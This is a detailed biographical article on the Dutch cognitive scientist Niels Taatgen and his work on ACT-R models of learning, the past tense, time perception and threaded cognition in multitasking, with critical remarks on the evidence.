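# Niels Taatgen: his career and work in cognitive modelling

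## Study in Groningen and the 1999 thesis on learning

Niels Taatgen (born 1964) is a Dutch cognitive scientist and professor of cognitive modelling at the University of Groningen. A cognitive model is a computer simulation of how a person does a task. Researchers can compare its errors and response times with those of people. Taatgen models how people learn skills, do two things at once, judge short stretches of time and carry skills over from one task to another. He is best known for threaded cognition, a theory of multitasking, and for PRIMs, a system for modelling how different tasks share small elements of skill. Most of this work builds on ACT-R, a simulation system that the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his web page, *Niels Taatgen*, his main interest now is AI in education, using models of knowledge and skill to give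 each student exercises of the right difficulty.

### From computer science to cognitive science

In the foreword to his doctoral thesis, *Learning without Limits*, Taatgen (1999) traces his interest in human thinking back to Lego, which led him to electronics and then to an early home computer, a Commodore PET. He studied computer science in Groningen, where he became interested in the human brain as something even more complicated than a computer. Psychology then led him to the founding of a new programme at the university, Technische Cognitiewetenschap (roughly, cognitive science and engineering). John Michon, who had helped to create the programme, influenced his graduation project and his early doctoral research.

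Taatgen defended the thesis on 24 June 1999 and received his doctorate cum laude. Anderson sat on the assessment committee with Michon and the developmental psychologist Paul van Geert. According to the University of Groningen's profile page, *Taatgen, prof. dr. Niels*, Taatgen then stayed on as an assistant professor in the department of cognitive science, which later became the department of artificial intelligence.

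### Cognitive architectures and ACT-R

The thesis is based on ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, learning, perception and action that researchers use to model many different tasks. The term "architecture" comes from computing, where the same hardware runs different programs. In a cognitive model, the knowledge that a person brings to the task corresponds to the program. For example, if an experimenter asks people to add letters as if they were numbers, a model of the task may start with the order of the alphabet and ordinary addition facts, but not with sums of letters, because participants would have to learn those during the experiment.

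A cognitive architecture is a theory of the mind, and a good theory has to rule things out. A general-purpose computer can imitate any pattern of behaviour. Taatgen therefore considers it a bigger problem for an architecture to allow models of things people never do than to miss some things they do. He compared four architectures of the time and chose ACT-R. Of the other three, EPIC and 3CAPS had no learning, while Soar, developed by Allen Newell and colleagues, learned only after reaching an impasse and never forgot anything.

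ACT-R has two long-term stores. Declarative memory holds facts and examples, such as 2 + 6 = 8. Procedural memory holds production rules, which are if-then rules that each carry out one step of thought or action. For example, if the goal is to subtract one number from another and declarative memory contains an addition fact that links the two, a rule might give the missing number as the answer. With the fact above, this rule solves 8 − 2. When the program finishes a goal, it stores that goal as a new fact in declarative memory. Someone who has worked out a sum by counting can thus recall the answer the next time.

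Every fact has an activation, an estimate of the odds that the person needs it now. Part of the activation comes from the context: seeing an 8 and a 2 makes 2 + 6 = 8 easier to retrieve. The other part, the base-level activation B, depends on how often and how recently the person has used the fact:

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here t is the time since each past use, the sum runs over all the uses, and d sets how fast the effect of a use fades. Its standard value is 0.5. If someone used a fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the recent use contributes 10^−0.5, or 0.316, and the older one contributes 100^−0.5, or 0.1. The activation is then ln(0.316 + 0.1) ≈ −0.88. Without the recent use, it would be ln(0.1) ≈ −2.30.

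Activation also determines the speed of recall. With ACT-R's default settings, a retrieval takes e^(−B) seconds, ignoring context and the strength of the rule that does the retrieving. That is about 2.4 seconds for the fact with two uses and 10 seconds for the fact with one. A threshold on activation cuts off very slow retrievals, so a fact below it is in effect forgotten.

Several production rules often fit the same situation. ACT-R then selects the one with the highest expected gain, PG − C, where P is the estimated chance that the rule leads to the goal, G is the value of the goal, expressed as the number of seconds the person is willing to spend on it, and C is the estimated cost, also in seconds. If G is 10, a rule that succeeds 60% of the time and takes 2 seconds has a gain of 4, and ACT-R selects it over a rule that succeeds 80% of the time but takes 5 seconds, which has a gain of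 3. If G is 20, the gains are 10 and 11, so ACT-R selects the slower, more reliable rule. Someone who cares more about the outcome will therefore choose differently, which becomes important in the thesis.

### The argument of the thesis

Taatgen started from Newell's 1973 critique of psychology, "You can't play twenty questions with nature and win". Newell observed that psychologists kept discovering phenomena and then argued over them in pairs of opposites: one memory or two, gradual or sudden learning, conscious or unconscious. He thought that settling such questions one at a time would never add up to a theory of the mind. He recommended that researchers build a single system able to do any task, and study one complex task in full. Taatgen did both, and argues in the abstract of the thesis that many of the usual oppositions are of no use in understanding learning.

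Taatgen studied scheduling as his complex task, and he criticised a theory that Newell had helped to create. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through possible situations, in which each move turns one situation into another. Taatgen objects that this assumes people already know the possible moves. In the nine-dots puzzle, where four connected lines must pass through all nine dots in a square, people fail because they do not consider lines that run outside the square. People also forget results, switch strategies halfway and notice that they are getting nowhere. With experience, they merge small steps into larger ones, as when a pupil who has mastered arithmetic solves 2x + 3 = 7 in one step. Taatgen argues that all of these involve learning, which a theory of pure search leaves out.

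Scheduling suited this argument because it is what computer scientists call an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds solutions in every case without taking impractically long as the problems get larger. Ten tasks can already be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Taatgen concludes that nobody can be an ultimate expert in scheduling, with a finished method and nothing left to learn. A list of what an expert knows therefore cannot fully explain what the expert does, and a theory has to include the learning.

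The argument has two weaknesses. Computer scientists had not proved that NP-complete problems lack a fast general method, as Taatgen acknowledges. The mathematics also concerns problems of unlimited size, whereas his participants scheduled only a handful of tasks, few enough for a computer to try every order. They found these problems hard at least partly because they had to keep a half-finished schedule in mind. The case for learning therefore had to rest on how participants behaved.

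### The scheduling experiment

Each problem asked participants to divide tasks among workers with a fixed number of hours, so that certain tasks were finished before others began. In one, two workers have six hours each. Tasks A and B take one hour, C and D take two, and E and F take three. D must come before C, C before A, and both E and F before B. One solution gives E, C and A to one worker and D, F and B to the other, in that order.

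Eighteen Groningen undergraduates worked on scheduling problems in a two-hour session, thinking aloud. In one version they built the schedule by dragging blocks across the screen, while in the other they saw only the written conditions and had to work out the whole schedule in their heads. One group began with the blocks and the other with the written version, and they swapped after a break.

The written version took about twice as long, nearly 290 seconds per problem compared with just under 150. In the first half of the session, participants' times fell from about 1.3 to about 0.8 times the average for a given problem. Taatgen's estimated slope for the logarithm of the times corresponds to roughly 7% less time with each new problem. Participants started at different speeds, but there was no detectable difference in how fast they learned. After the break they stopped learning, although they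 still had plenty of room to improve. Taatgen suggests boredom, fatigue or a loss of motivation as the cause, but he didn't measure any of these.

The recordings show in more detail what people learned. One participant spent 793 seconds on the problem above. The program rejected four schedules in a row, two of them identical, and she fell silent. Then she reasoned that one worker could not do both E and F, because together they fill all six hours and B has to come after both. In a later problem she made the same inference after two failures. By the last problem of this kind she made it before trying any schedule, and she needed only 140 seconds. She also discovered that she could add up the lengths of the tasks to see which combinations exactly filled a worker's hours.

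To see whether others did the same, two observers scored the recordings for complex inferences. The average number rose from 0.5 on the first problem to more than two on the eighth. This increase rests mainly on seven participants, and the observers reached an acceptable level of agreement only after Taatgen had dropped the categories they scored unreliably and merged two others. Still, unlike solution times alone, the recordings show that people searched, got stuck, discovered a new strategy and went back to searching with it. Psychologists had treated search and insight as rival accounts of problem solving, but here both occurred within a single problem, and the insight was a piece of ordinary reasoning.

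### One memory for implicit and explicit learning

Participants in the written version spent much of their time repeating partial schedules to themselves, which led Taatgen to another of the oppositions, between explicit and implicit learning. Explicit learning is deliberate, as in memorising a list, while implicit learning happens without any intention to learn. Endel Tulving and colleagues had found in 1982 that the two seem to fade at different rates. People studied 96 words and recognised 58% of them after an hour, but only 24% after a week. They also completed 49% of word fragments when they had studied the word, against 30% for new words, and this advantage was as large after a week as after an hour. Some psychologists explained such results by two separate memory systems.

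Taatgen reproduced this difference in forgetting with a single memory system. In his model, studying a word strengthens both the word itself, which the person has known for years, and the new fact that the word was on the list. Because the new fact has not been used before, its activation soon drops too low for retrieval. The familiar word stays slightly more active than other words, which is enough to help the person complete a word fragment. The model shows that a difference in forgetting is poor evidence for two memory systems, though it does not show that the brain has only one.

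He then redefined implicit learning as what the architecture's mechanisms do all the time, and explicit learning as the use of strategies that exploit those mechanisms, such as repeating a word to raise its activation. On this view, people have to learn how to learn. Studies of children fit this idea. Both 7- and 11-year-olds remember the last words of a list well, but only the older children do well on the first words, which benefit from systematic repetition.

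### Examples and rules

Another long-running dispute was whether a skilled person follows general rules or remembers earlier examples. Taatgen tested his answer on experiments by Anderson, Jon Fincham and Scott Douglass. Participants memorised facts about sports, for instance that hockey was played on Saturday at 3 and then on Monday at 1. They then learned that each fact stood for a rule, which for hockey was to add two to the day and subtract two from the hour. Given the time of one match, they had to work out the time of the other.

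The task can reveal both kinds of knowledge. A production rule works in one direction only, so people who rely on rules should be slower when reasoning from the second match back to the first. People who rely on examples should be faster on days and times they have seen often. Both effects appeared in the experiments.

Taatgen gave his model four ways to find an answer:

- Analogy: recall the original sports fact, work out the relation in it and apply it. This is slow, but needs nothing beyond the instructions.
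- Declarative rule: recall a stored statement such as "hockey means add two days" and apply it.
- Production rule: apply the relation directly, without first recalling a statement of it.
- Example: recall the answer to the same question from an earlier trial. This is the fastest, but it takes seven to nine stored examples to cover each sport.

In the first experiment, participants practised four sports for three days, each in one direction. The model's response times over those days explained 94% of the variance in the average times. On the fourth day participants met all eight sports in both directions, with the following average times in seconds:

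| Type of question | Participants | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Practised direction | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Reversed direction | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| Sport not practised | 13 | 16 |

The model reproduced the order of the results but matched their sizes less well. Reversal slowed it by only 0.9 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for people, and it was too slow on sports without practice. In a more demanding test, Taatgen kept the settings from the first experiment and ran the model on two others. It was faster on repeated examples there too. In the last experiment, the slowdown from reversal grew until the fourth day and shrank on the fifth for both the model and the participants, as examples began to take over from rules.

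Not every task allows both. In the Sugar Factory task, for example, participants try to keep the output of a simulated factory at 9,000 tons by choosing the number of workers. Output depends on that number, the previous output and chance. People improve without being able to state the rule. Taatgen's colleague Dieter Wallach built an ACT-R model that stores what happened on each trial and recalls the most similar case. It matched the participants about as well as an earlier model that needed more assumptions.

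### How one kind of knowledge produces another

Together, these models form a theory of how people acquire a skill. People new to a task begin with a slow, general method, such as analogy with an example in the instructions. They store each solution in declarative memory as an example, without intending to learn. If the method is slow or often goes wrong, they may stop to work out a general relation and store it as a declarative rule. Applying that rule allows them to form a production rule. Solving problems with either kind of rule adds new examples to memory.

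All these forms of knowledge compete, and the model uses the one with the highest expected gain. It uses examples where rules are hard to find, as in Sugar Factory, and rules where every problem is different and the regularity is plain. In the sports task the balance shifted overnight, and the model began the second day relying more on production rules, because many of its examples had faded while the few rules had had more practice.

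Reflection has to compete in the same way. Working out a new strategy takes effort, and a beginner has no reason to think that plain search will fail. Taatgen put this trade-off into a small mathematical model of someone who never finds the solution. With the goal worth 20, the simulated person searches for 155 seconds, stops to reflect, searches again, and gives up after 533 seconds. With the goal worth 15, the person reflects once and gives up after 393 seconds. With the goal worth 12, the person never reflects. This would explain why tired or bored participants stopped improving after the break, though Taatgen chose the model's settings rather than fitting them to the participants' data.

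The strategies for reflection are themselves skills, and another model shows the effect of lacking some of them. In a classic experiment, children learn to say "yes" to white blocks and "no" to black ones, until the experimenter changes the rule without telling them. Fast learners adjust more easily when the answers are reversed, so that black now means "yes", while slow learners do so when size starts to matter instead of colour. Taatgen's model behaved like the fast learners when it had eight general production rules for working out how to do a new task, and like the slow learners when it had only two of them.

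The thesis then returns to scheduling with a model that combines these ideas. The model stores declarative rules in a format that suits any task. It solves small scheduling problems, learns from them and produces a running commentary like the participants'.

### Limits that the thesis admits

Taatgen wrote the eight general rules himself. He asks where people get such rules and suggests that studying child development could answer this, but he leaves the question open. He is also cautious about his measures of fit. One of his models of word-list memory explained 91% of the variance but clearly overestimated how well people remember the first words.

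Another unresolved issue is that the models use two values for the speed of forgetting, though a fixed architecture should need only one. The models of word-list recall used the standard decay of 0.5. With that value, the model of Tulving's experiment forgot everything within a week, so Taatgen lowered it to 0.3 there and in the sports task. After a week, a single use of a fact counts about fourteen times as much at 0.3 as at 0.5.

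The most serious limit was in how ACT-R learned new production rules. The program first needed a goal to build a special structure in declarative memory, containing an example of the problem before and after the step and the fact that connected the two. ACT-R then turned this structure into a rule. Taatgen asks how people could intentionally learn production rules when they have no conscious access to them. He calls some of the steps cognitively awkward and notes that ACT-R's developers regarded the mechanism as tentative. He thought rule learning should be automatic and might eventually not need the special structure. The mechanism was already called production compilation, a name later given to a quite different mechanism that merges two rules used in succession.

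## Learning new rules: the work with John Anderson, 1999–2009

Within weeks of defending his thesis, Taatgen left for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He was a visiting scholar there from July to December 1999, according to his *Brief Resumé of Niels Taatgen*. His thesis had criticized how ACT-R learned production rules, and during this sabbatical he developed a replacement, production compilation. He first applied it to how children learn the English past tense, as he explains in *Skill Acquisition*, a page on his website. The next version of ACT-R included the mechanism.

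In September 2003 Taatgen became a visiting researcher in psychology at Carnegie Mellon while remaining an associate professor in Groningen. His old *Publications* page lists him in Groningen in September, October and May, and in Pittsburgh for the rest of the year. During these years he also worked with Anderson and Hedderik van Rijn on a model of time perception, and with Dario Salvucci on threaded cognition. According to his home page, he returned to Groningen in 2009 as a full professor and started the cognitive modelling group.

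### How production compilation works

Production compilation merges two production rules that a model uses one after the other. If the first rule requests a fact from declarative memory and the second rule uses that fact, the merged rule has the fact built in and no longer needs to retrieve it. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, illustrate this with the addition of three numbers. The model starts with general rules, including these two:

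- Rule 1: If the goal is to add three numbers, request the sum of the first two from memory.
- Rule 2: If the goal is to add three numbers and memory has supplied the sum of the first two, request the sum of that result and the third number.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. After Rule 1, the model retrieves the fact 1 + 2 = 3, and Rule 2 uses it. ACT-R can now form a new rule:

- Merged rule: If the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, request the sum of 3 and the third number from memory.

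The merged rule replaces two steps with one and saves a retrieval, which is slow because declarative memory supplies only one item at a time. It also removes the risk that the retrieval fails, but it only works for sums that begin with 1 and 2. Further merging can produce an even narrower rule, which answers 6 as soon as the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3. Such rules are useful only for problems that come up often. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn such a rule for 1, 2 and 3, but not for 9, 3 and 4.

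Earlier architectures also merged rules, but with fewer limits. ACT*, a predecessor of ACT-R, and Soar could both learn a single rule that adds any three numbers in one step, which people generally can't do even with a lot of practice. Anderson had abandoned the ACT* mechanism because it lacked empirical support and produced faulty rules, some of which sent the program into an endless loop. Production compilation keeps merged rules small by allowing each one at most one request to declarative memory, the same limit that applies to every other rule in ACT-R.

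In the first version of the mechanism, ACT-R creates a new rule only after the two original rules have been used enough, and gives it a lower expected gain than theirs. ACT-R chooses between rules partly at random, so it still tries the new one occasionally. If the new rule is quicker, its expected gain rises until the model usually selects it. The old rules remain available for cases the new one does not cover.

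### Why children say "broke", then "breaked", then "broke"

Children learning English often say "broke" correctly at first, later start to say "breaked", and eventually return to "broke". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because performance on irregular verbs gets worse before it improves. The overuse of -ed is easy to explain, since the child has just discovered the ending, but it is harder to explain why the child stops, since parents rarely correct such errors. In *Why do children learn to say "Broke"?* (2002), Taatgen and Anderson built a model that goes through all three stages without correction.

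The model begins with three general strategies:

- Retrieval: recall the past tense of this particular verb.
- Analogy: recall the past tense of some other verb and apply its pattern.
- No change: use the verb as it is, so that "break" also serves as the past tense.

The model's vocabulary consists of 478 verbs that children or their parents had used in an earlier study. Of these, 389 are regular, but the 89 irregular verbs account for about three quarters of all uses. Every 2,000 simulated seconds, the model receives two correct past tenses and has to produce one itself, which comes to about 1,300 productions a month. The program draws the verbs at random, with common verbs more likely to come up. The model stores the forms it receives and the forms it produces, including its mistakes, in declarative memory.

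The model starts with an empty memory and can only leave verbs unchanged. As examples accumulate, it begins to retrieve past tenses such as "broke", and occasionally it tries analogy, which uses two production rules. If the model recalls "work" and "worked", one rule copies the ending -ed from the example, and the other copies the verb being inflected, because "work" stays the same in "worked". Production compilation merges the two rules and builds in the retrieved ending. The result is the regular English rule of adding -ed to a verb to form its past tense. Production compilation only makes rules more specific, but the two analogy rules are so general that the merged rule still applies to every verb.

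The model learns this rule in the second simulated month, and by about the fourth it chooses the rule over leaving verbs unchanged. It still tries retrieval first, but when it fails to retrieve "broke", it now produces "breaked" instead of "break". Over time the correct forms in the input make "broke" more active in memory, so retrieval fails less often and the errors fade without any feedback that "breaked" is wrong.

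The model measures effort in time. Taatgen and Anderson assumed that adding an ending takes an extra 0.6 seconds, because the speaker has to adjust the pronunciation, and that leaving the verb unchanged adds 0.9 seconds, because the speaker has to indicate the past another way, such as with the word "yesterday". Retrieving a past tense from memory involves neither delay, so it remains the preferred strategy. Earlier theories with both rules and memorised exceptions had assumed that a remembered exception blocks the rule. Taatgen and Anderson derive this from efficiency, but their explanation depends on the extra time they assumed for adding an ending.

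The model also suggests that the U-shape is partly a product of how researchers count errors. When a child says "break" for "broke", observers often can't tell that the child meant the past tense, so the usual measure leaves such cases out. With these errors included, the model's accuracy on irregular verbs hardly dips, but its errors change from a type that observers miss to one that they notice.

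Taatgen and Anderson compared the model with records of two children, Adam and Sarah. Both children, like the model, began making the errors when they started to mark regular verbs for the past much more often, though the errors set in more gradually in the children. Neither child had begun to recover when the recordings ended, so the evidence for recovery comes from other children, whose error rate falls from 4.2% in preschoolers to 1% in fourth grade. Children and the model both make more errors on rarer irregular verbs, but the correlation is stronger in the model (−0.59, against −0.34 for children).

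The model stores its own errors, which could also explain why correcting a child can fail. In one recorded conversation, an adult repeatedly said "held" while a child went on saying "holded". Both forms came up equally often, so the model would have strengthened them equally. The model made more errors of this kind when Taatgen and Anderson reduced its input relative to its own speech.

In another simulation, they removed the input and let the model invent its own past tenses. It ended up with mostly irregular forms for common verbs and regular forms for rare ones, as in English. An irregular form is worth remembering if the speaker needs it often, but relying on a rule is more efficient for a rare verb. This would explain why languages keep irregular verbs and even gain new ones.

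### The debate with connectionists

The main rivals of this model were connectionist models, networks of simple units that learn by gradually adjusting the connections between them. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had published the first such model of the past tense in 1986. It had no separate store of rules, but it too produced a U-shape. Taatgen and Anderson objected that this happened only because the model's vocabulary suddenly grew from ten to 420 verbs, whereas children's vocabularies grow gradually. Later networks worked with less abrupt growth, but one prominent model hardly applied the regular pattern to new verbs unless at least half of the verbs were regular. In children's speech, only 25% to 30% of the verbs used are regular.

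Networks also needed the correct answer to adjust their connections. Some connectionists proposed that children silently predict the past tenses they are about to hear and learn from their errors. Taatgen and Anderson replied that children would then learn nothing from speaking, although practice is important in almost every other skill.

In *Extending the Past-tense Debate* (2001), Taatgen had already applied the same approach to German plurals, a harder case for networks. German has several plural endings, and some researchers regard -s as the default even though it is the rarest. In his sample of 472 nouns, it made up only about 1% of the plurals in use. The model took ten simulated months to learn the rule for -s, but soon afterwards selected it over the other endings. This result depends on the assumption that -s takes slightly less effort because it adds only a sound, while other endings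 add a syllable. Other researchers dispute that German has a default plural.

The connectionists responded in 2003 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, after Anderson and Christian Lebiere had graded both approaches on criteria adapted from Newell. In *Developing a domain-general framework for cognition*, McClelland, Plaut and colleagues accepted that ACT-R had adopted many connectionist ideas, such as gradual learning, but objected that it uses only one production rule at a time. In English, 59% of irregular past tenses end in a d or t sound, much like regular ones. In a network, the connections that add a t sound to "like" also help turn "keep" into "kept". In Taatgen and Anderson's model, a verb either follows the rule or is an exception, so "kept" is no easier to learn than an arbitrary form.

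Taatgen and Anderson had already offered an explanation for part of this pattern. Verbs that end in d or t need an extra syllable for the regular past tense, as in "needed", which makes an irregular form more attractive. These verbs make up 35% of irregular verbs but only 11% of regular ones, and many of them keep the final sound, as in "hit" and "fed". This doesn't explain "kept", so the criticism holds on that point.

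Another contribution to the exchange, *Commentary on Anderson & Lebiere*, questioned how much evidence the model provides for ACT-R. A successful model may be no evidence for its architecture, just as a successful algorithm is no evidence for the programming language it is written in. Any memory that loses rare words would help to explain why irregular verbs tend to be common. Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected instead that the criteria rewarded theories for the number of areas they covered, when a stricter test would assess which false predictions they exclude. His own model does exclude something, because a language in which the common verbs were regular and the rare ones irregular would count against it.

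The first model also looked better than it was because it represented each verb as a single symbol, without sounds, and so could never say "brang" by analogy with "sang". Children do make such errors, but very rarely. In *Constraints on Generalization*, Taatgen and Dijkstra (2003) therefore divided each syllable into its opening consonants, vowel and closing consonants, and added analogy rules that copy a vowel change from a similar-sounding verb.

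The new model did produce "brang", as well as "mook" for "made" and "rid" for "rode", but it made only ten such errors in 35,000 past tenses, or about 0.03%. An earlier study had put the rate in children at 0.19%, a figure that also includes blends such as "sanged". The errors stay rare because a new rule has to arise several times before it can compete, and while any regular verb can lead to the -ed rule, few combinations of verbs lead to the rule behind "brang". Taatgen and Dijkstra contrasted their model with networks, which tended to make many kinds of errors that children avoid. The model made no blends, though. They suggested that a child who says "sanged" has mistaken "sang" for a present tense, but left this for later work.

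### Learning to control air traffic

Forming the past tense involves a single, small decision. Taatgen and Lee used a simplified air traffic control game, which psychologists use in experiments, to test whether production compilation could also explain how people learn a complex skill. Planes wait in a queue, and the player moves them into one of 12 positions at three levels, brings them down to the lowest level and lands them on one of four runways. Wind, weather and type of plane determine which runways are allowed. The player earns 50 points for each landing, loses 10 for breaking a rule and loses 100 for letting a plane run out of fuel.

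The model starts with no production rules for this game. Its instructions are facts in declarative memory, such as "press enter" and "look at the wind direction", and general rules retrieve them one by one and carry them out. With practice, production compilation turns the instructions into rules for the game. One such rule presses the enter key and moves the eyes to the wind direction at the same time, without retrieving an instruction.

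Taatgen and Lee compared the model with 65 undergraduates over ten trials of ten minutes each. They left all of ACT-R's settings at their default values, so they could not adjust these to fit the results. They made the comparison at three levels:

- Planes landed: the model explained 97% of the variance across trials, but it was better than the students at the start.
- Time per subtask: it explained 98% of the variance in the time to land a plane and 91% for taking one from the queue. It was slower than the students on the queue, and much slower at moving planes between levels.
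- Time per keystroke during landings: it explained 87% of the variance and got the order of the keystrokes right, from fastest to slowest. It took too long to find and select a plane and was slightly too fast with the arrow keys.

Explained variance shows whether the model's times rise and fall with people's, so it can be high even where the model is consistently slow. Taatgen and Lee attribute most of the differences to strategy. The model always checks whether it can land a plane before it moves another, while people may move several in a row. The model also starts with the location of everything on the screen, which people have to discover.

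The model did change its strategy in one way without being instructed to. At first it took a plane from the queue, landed it and fetched the next. As it became faster, planes arrived sooner than the runways became free, so it began to keep a supply of them at the lowest level. People make the same change. In an earlier version, Taatgen had varied the model's working memory, speed of production compilation and speed of movement. These settings correlated with performance at different stages of practice in the same pattern as people's abilities do.

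### The minimal control principle

In the air traffic model, each instruction is tied to the one before it, so the model has to keep track of its place in the sequence. This makes it hard to explain why practice makes people more flexible as well as faster. Taatgen therefore dropped the fixed order. In his later models, every instruction has conditions for when it applies, and the situation largely determines what to do next. Someone making tea, for example, does not need to remember being at step three if the kettle has boiled and the cup is still empty.

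From this he derived the minimal control principle: people organise their knowledge of a task so that they need as little internal control as possible. In a model, the amount of control corresponds to the number of control states, the internal markers of the model's place in the task. With fewer control states, more control comes from the environment, and an interruption or unexpected event disrupts the model less.

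Taatgen tested the practical value of this idea on the flight management system of a Boeing 777, the computer into which pilots enter their route. NASA and the US Air Force funded the work, and he published the main experiments with Huss, Dickison and Anderson in 2008. According to his overview page, *Research*, pilots usually memorise procedures as lists of steps, forget the ones they seldom use and have trouble adapting them to new circumstances. The experiments compared two kinds of instruction:

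- List: "Press the LEGS key."
- Context: the same step, together with when to take it (the pilot wants to see the LEGS page) and what it does (the key opens that page).

People with context instructions learned faster and did better on new problems. They also made fewer unnecessary presses of the LEGS key, as the principle would predict, because someone already on the right page can see that the step does not apply. Eye-tracking showed that they carried out 71% of the safety-critical checks, compared with 46% for people who had learned from lists. However, context instructions also contain more information than lists. Their success shows that explaining when and why to take a step helps, but it is weaker evidence that people store the skill as the model does.

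## Multitasking and the sense of time: the work with Salvucci and van Rijn

In *An Integrated Theory of Prospective Time Interval Estimation* (2007), Taatgen, van Rijn and Anderson added a clock to ACT-R so that they could model timing as one part of a larger task. Psychologists had mostly studied time estimation by itself. Typing on a phone with a numeric keypad is an example of timing within a larger task. D, E and F share the 3 key, and three quick presses give an F, so to type "DE" the user presses the key once, waits about a second and presses it twice more. With practice, people learn this pause while thinking about the message.

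### A clock that slows down

The clock produces pulses, and a counter adds them up from the start of an interval. The model stores the total in memory. To reproduce the interval, it restarts the clock and responds when the counter reaches the same number. Earlier models worked in much the same way, but in this one each pulse tends to be longer than the one before:

tₙ₊₁ = a·tₙ + noise

Here tₙ is the length of a pulse, a is 1.1, and the first pulse lasts 11 milliseconds. The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5% of a·tₙ. Without noise, the first three pulses last 11, 12.1 and 13.3 milliseconds, and n pulses together take 110 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) milliseconds. Two seconds is about 31 pulses, five seconds about 40 and eight seconds about 45. Taatgen and colleagues report 33, 42 and 47, with the same gaps between them.

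These distances explain a bias in how people compare intervals. In an earlier experiment, participants learned a two-second tone and an eight-second tone, and then judged whether other tones were closer in length to the short or the long one. They judged a five-second tone, which is exactly halfway, to be closer to the long tone about 80% of the time. In the model, five seconds is nine pulses from the short tone and five from the long one. The slowing clock also explains why people are less precise about longer intervals. Two seconds into an interval, a pulse lasts about 0.2 seconds, but after eight seconds it lasts about 0.7 seconds.

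Taatgen and colleagues chose the three settings to fit another experiment, in which people reproduced intervals of 8, 12 and 21 seconds. They kept the same settings for the comparison of tones, so it tested the clock on data the settings had not been fitted to.

### Estimating time during another task

A demanding second task can distort people's sense of time. According to the attentional gate theory, pulses reach the counter only while a person attends to time, so a harder task slows the count. Someone who learned an interval during an easy task should respond too late when the task becomes hard. In Taatgen and colleagues' model, the clock keeps running whatever else the person does. But the person has to use declarative memory to compare the count with past experience, and the other task may be using it. A harder task should therefore make people miss responses but have little effect on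 their time estimates.

To test this, they had 40 Carnegie Mellon students respond to items in two boxes on a screen. In the easy version, students responded to the letter A and ignored B. In the hard version, they responded to correct sums and ignored incorrect ones. Seven seconds into each 13-second trial, clicking a separate button raised the value of the left box from 30 to 100 points per correct response. The students had to learn this timing by trial and error. Taatgen and colleagues e-mailed the model's predictions to other ACT-R researchers a week before the experiment began.

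Students who started with sums often did not click at all, and their clicks were no more accurate than chance. In the first phase, 148 of their 294 clicks fell within three seconds of the right moment, compared with 408 of 590 for students who started with letters. When the task changed from letters to sums, students missed more trials, but the timing of their clicks did not shift significantly. The model correctly predicted all these results, but it wrongly predicted that students who learned the interval with letters would later do better on sums than those who had only done sums.

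An earlier experiment with 32 students gave the gate theory more support. After the task changed from letters to sums, the students clicked about 0.7 seconds later on average. The model produced a delay of 0.4 seconds, because it had to finish a sum before it could click. The students' delay also built up gradually, whereas a slower count should have affected their clicks at once.

Taatgen and van Rijn then studied how people time several overlapping intervals. Taatgen explains in *Time perception* that people do this reasonably well, but with systematic errors that suggest they have only one clock. Taatgen and van Rijn also found that memories of different intervals contaminate each other.

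### Threaded cognition

In the timing model, a second task interferes with timing because both need declarative memory. Taatgen and Dario Salvucci, a computer scientist at Drexel University, developed this idea into a general theory of multitasking. In *Threaded Cognition* (2008), Salvucci and Taatgen treat each task as a thread, which is all the mental processing that serves one goal. Several threads can be active at once, but they share vision, hearing, speech, the hands, declarative memory and the procedural resource, which takes 50 milliseconds to apply each production rule. These resources can work at the same time, but each can serve only one thread at a time.

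A thread takes a free resource as soon as it needs one and releases it as soon as it has finished. If two threads need the procedural resource at once, the one that has gone longest without using it goes first. Because only a production rule can start the use of another resource, this order also determines which waiting thread gets vision or memory. No separate supervisor plans or schedules the tasks.

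Salvucci and Taatgen applied the theory to dialling a phone while driving. The driving thread finds a nearby point on the road and then a more distant one, steers and adjusts the speed, and checks whether the car is stable. If it isn't, the thread repeats these steps at once; otherwise it pauses briefly. The dialling thread remembers a seven-digit number as a block of three digits and a block of four. Together they run as follows:

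1. The dialling thread recalls the first block and its first digit. This only needs memory, so the driving thread can go on steering.
2. Once the car is stable, the driving thread pauses. The dialling thread takes over vision and finds the right button.
3. The hand presses the button under visual guidance, while the dialling thread already recalls the next digit.
4. The dialling thread continues until the block is complete. Until then, the driving thread cannot get the vision it needs to steer.
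5. While the dialling thread recalls the second block, vision is free again. The driving thread uses it to correct the car until it is stable.

Salvucci and Taatgen compared this model with people in a driving simulator, who dialled by pressing seven digits, pressing a single speed-dial number, speaking the digits or speaking a name such as "office". The model explained 99% of the variance in dialling times and 96% of the variance in the car's sideways speed, a measure of how unsteadily people drove. Both the people and the model drove less steadily when pressing buttons, but not when speaking. The percentages are based on only eight average dialling times and five average speeds, and Salvucci and Taatgen adjusted one setting of the driving model for this simulator. Still, they had built the driving model for other purposes, and they had removed from the dialling model all instructions about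 when to switch tasks.

### The case against a supervisor

Many theories of multitasking include an executive process, such as the central executive in Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, that manages the tasks. Salvucci and Taatgen object that people can combine two familiar tasks, such as washing dishes and doing mental arithmetic, the first time they try, before they have had a chance to learn an executive process for that pair.

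A general executive for all tasks would avoid this problem, but it had proved hard to build. David Kieras and colleagues tried two versions in the EPIC architecture. Neither adequately explained how people keep a moving cursor on a target while responding to arrows, so they went back to an executive designed for those two tasks. Salvucci and Taatgen simply ran a model of each task as a thread. The combination explained 97% of the variance in tracking errors and 74% of the variance in response times to the arrows, which was comparable to the more complicated models.

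Other psychologists, notably Harold Pashler, attributed interference to a single central bottleneck that handles both choosing a response and retrieving information from memory. Salvucci and Taatgen separate the two because practice affects them differently. In an experiment by Eric Schumacher and colleagues, participants pressed a key to show the position of a circle and said a number to indicate the pitch of a tone. At first they were slower when they did both at once, but by the fifth day this slowdown had disappeared.

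In the model, beginners have to keep recalling the instructions for both tasks, so the threads compete for declarative memory. Production compilation gradually builds the instructions into rules, which removes the competition. Each rule still occupies the procedural resource, but so briefly that the two tasks need not interfere with each other. The model explained 96% of the variance in response times.

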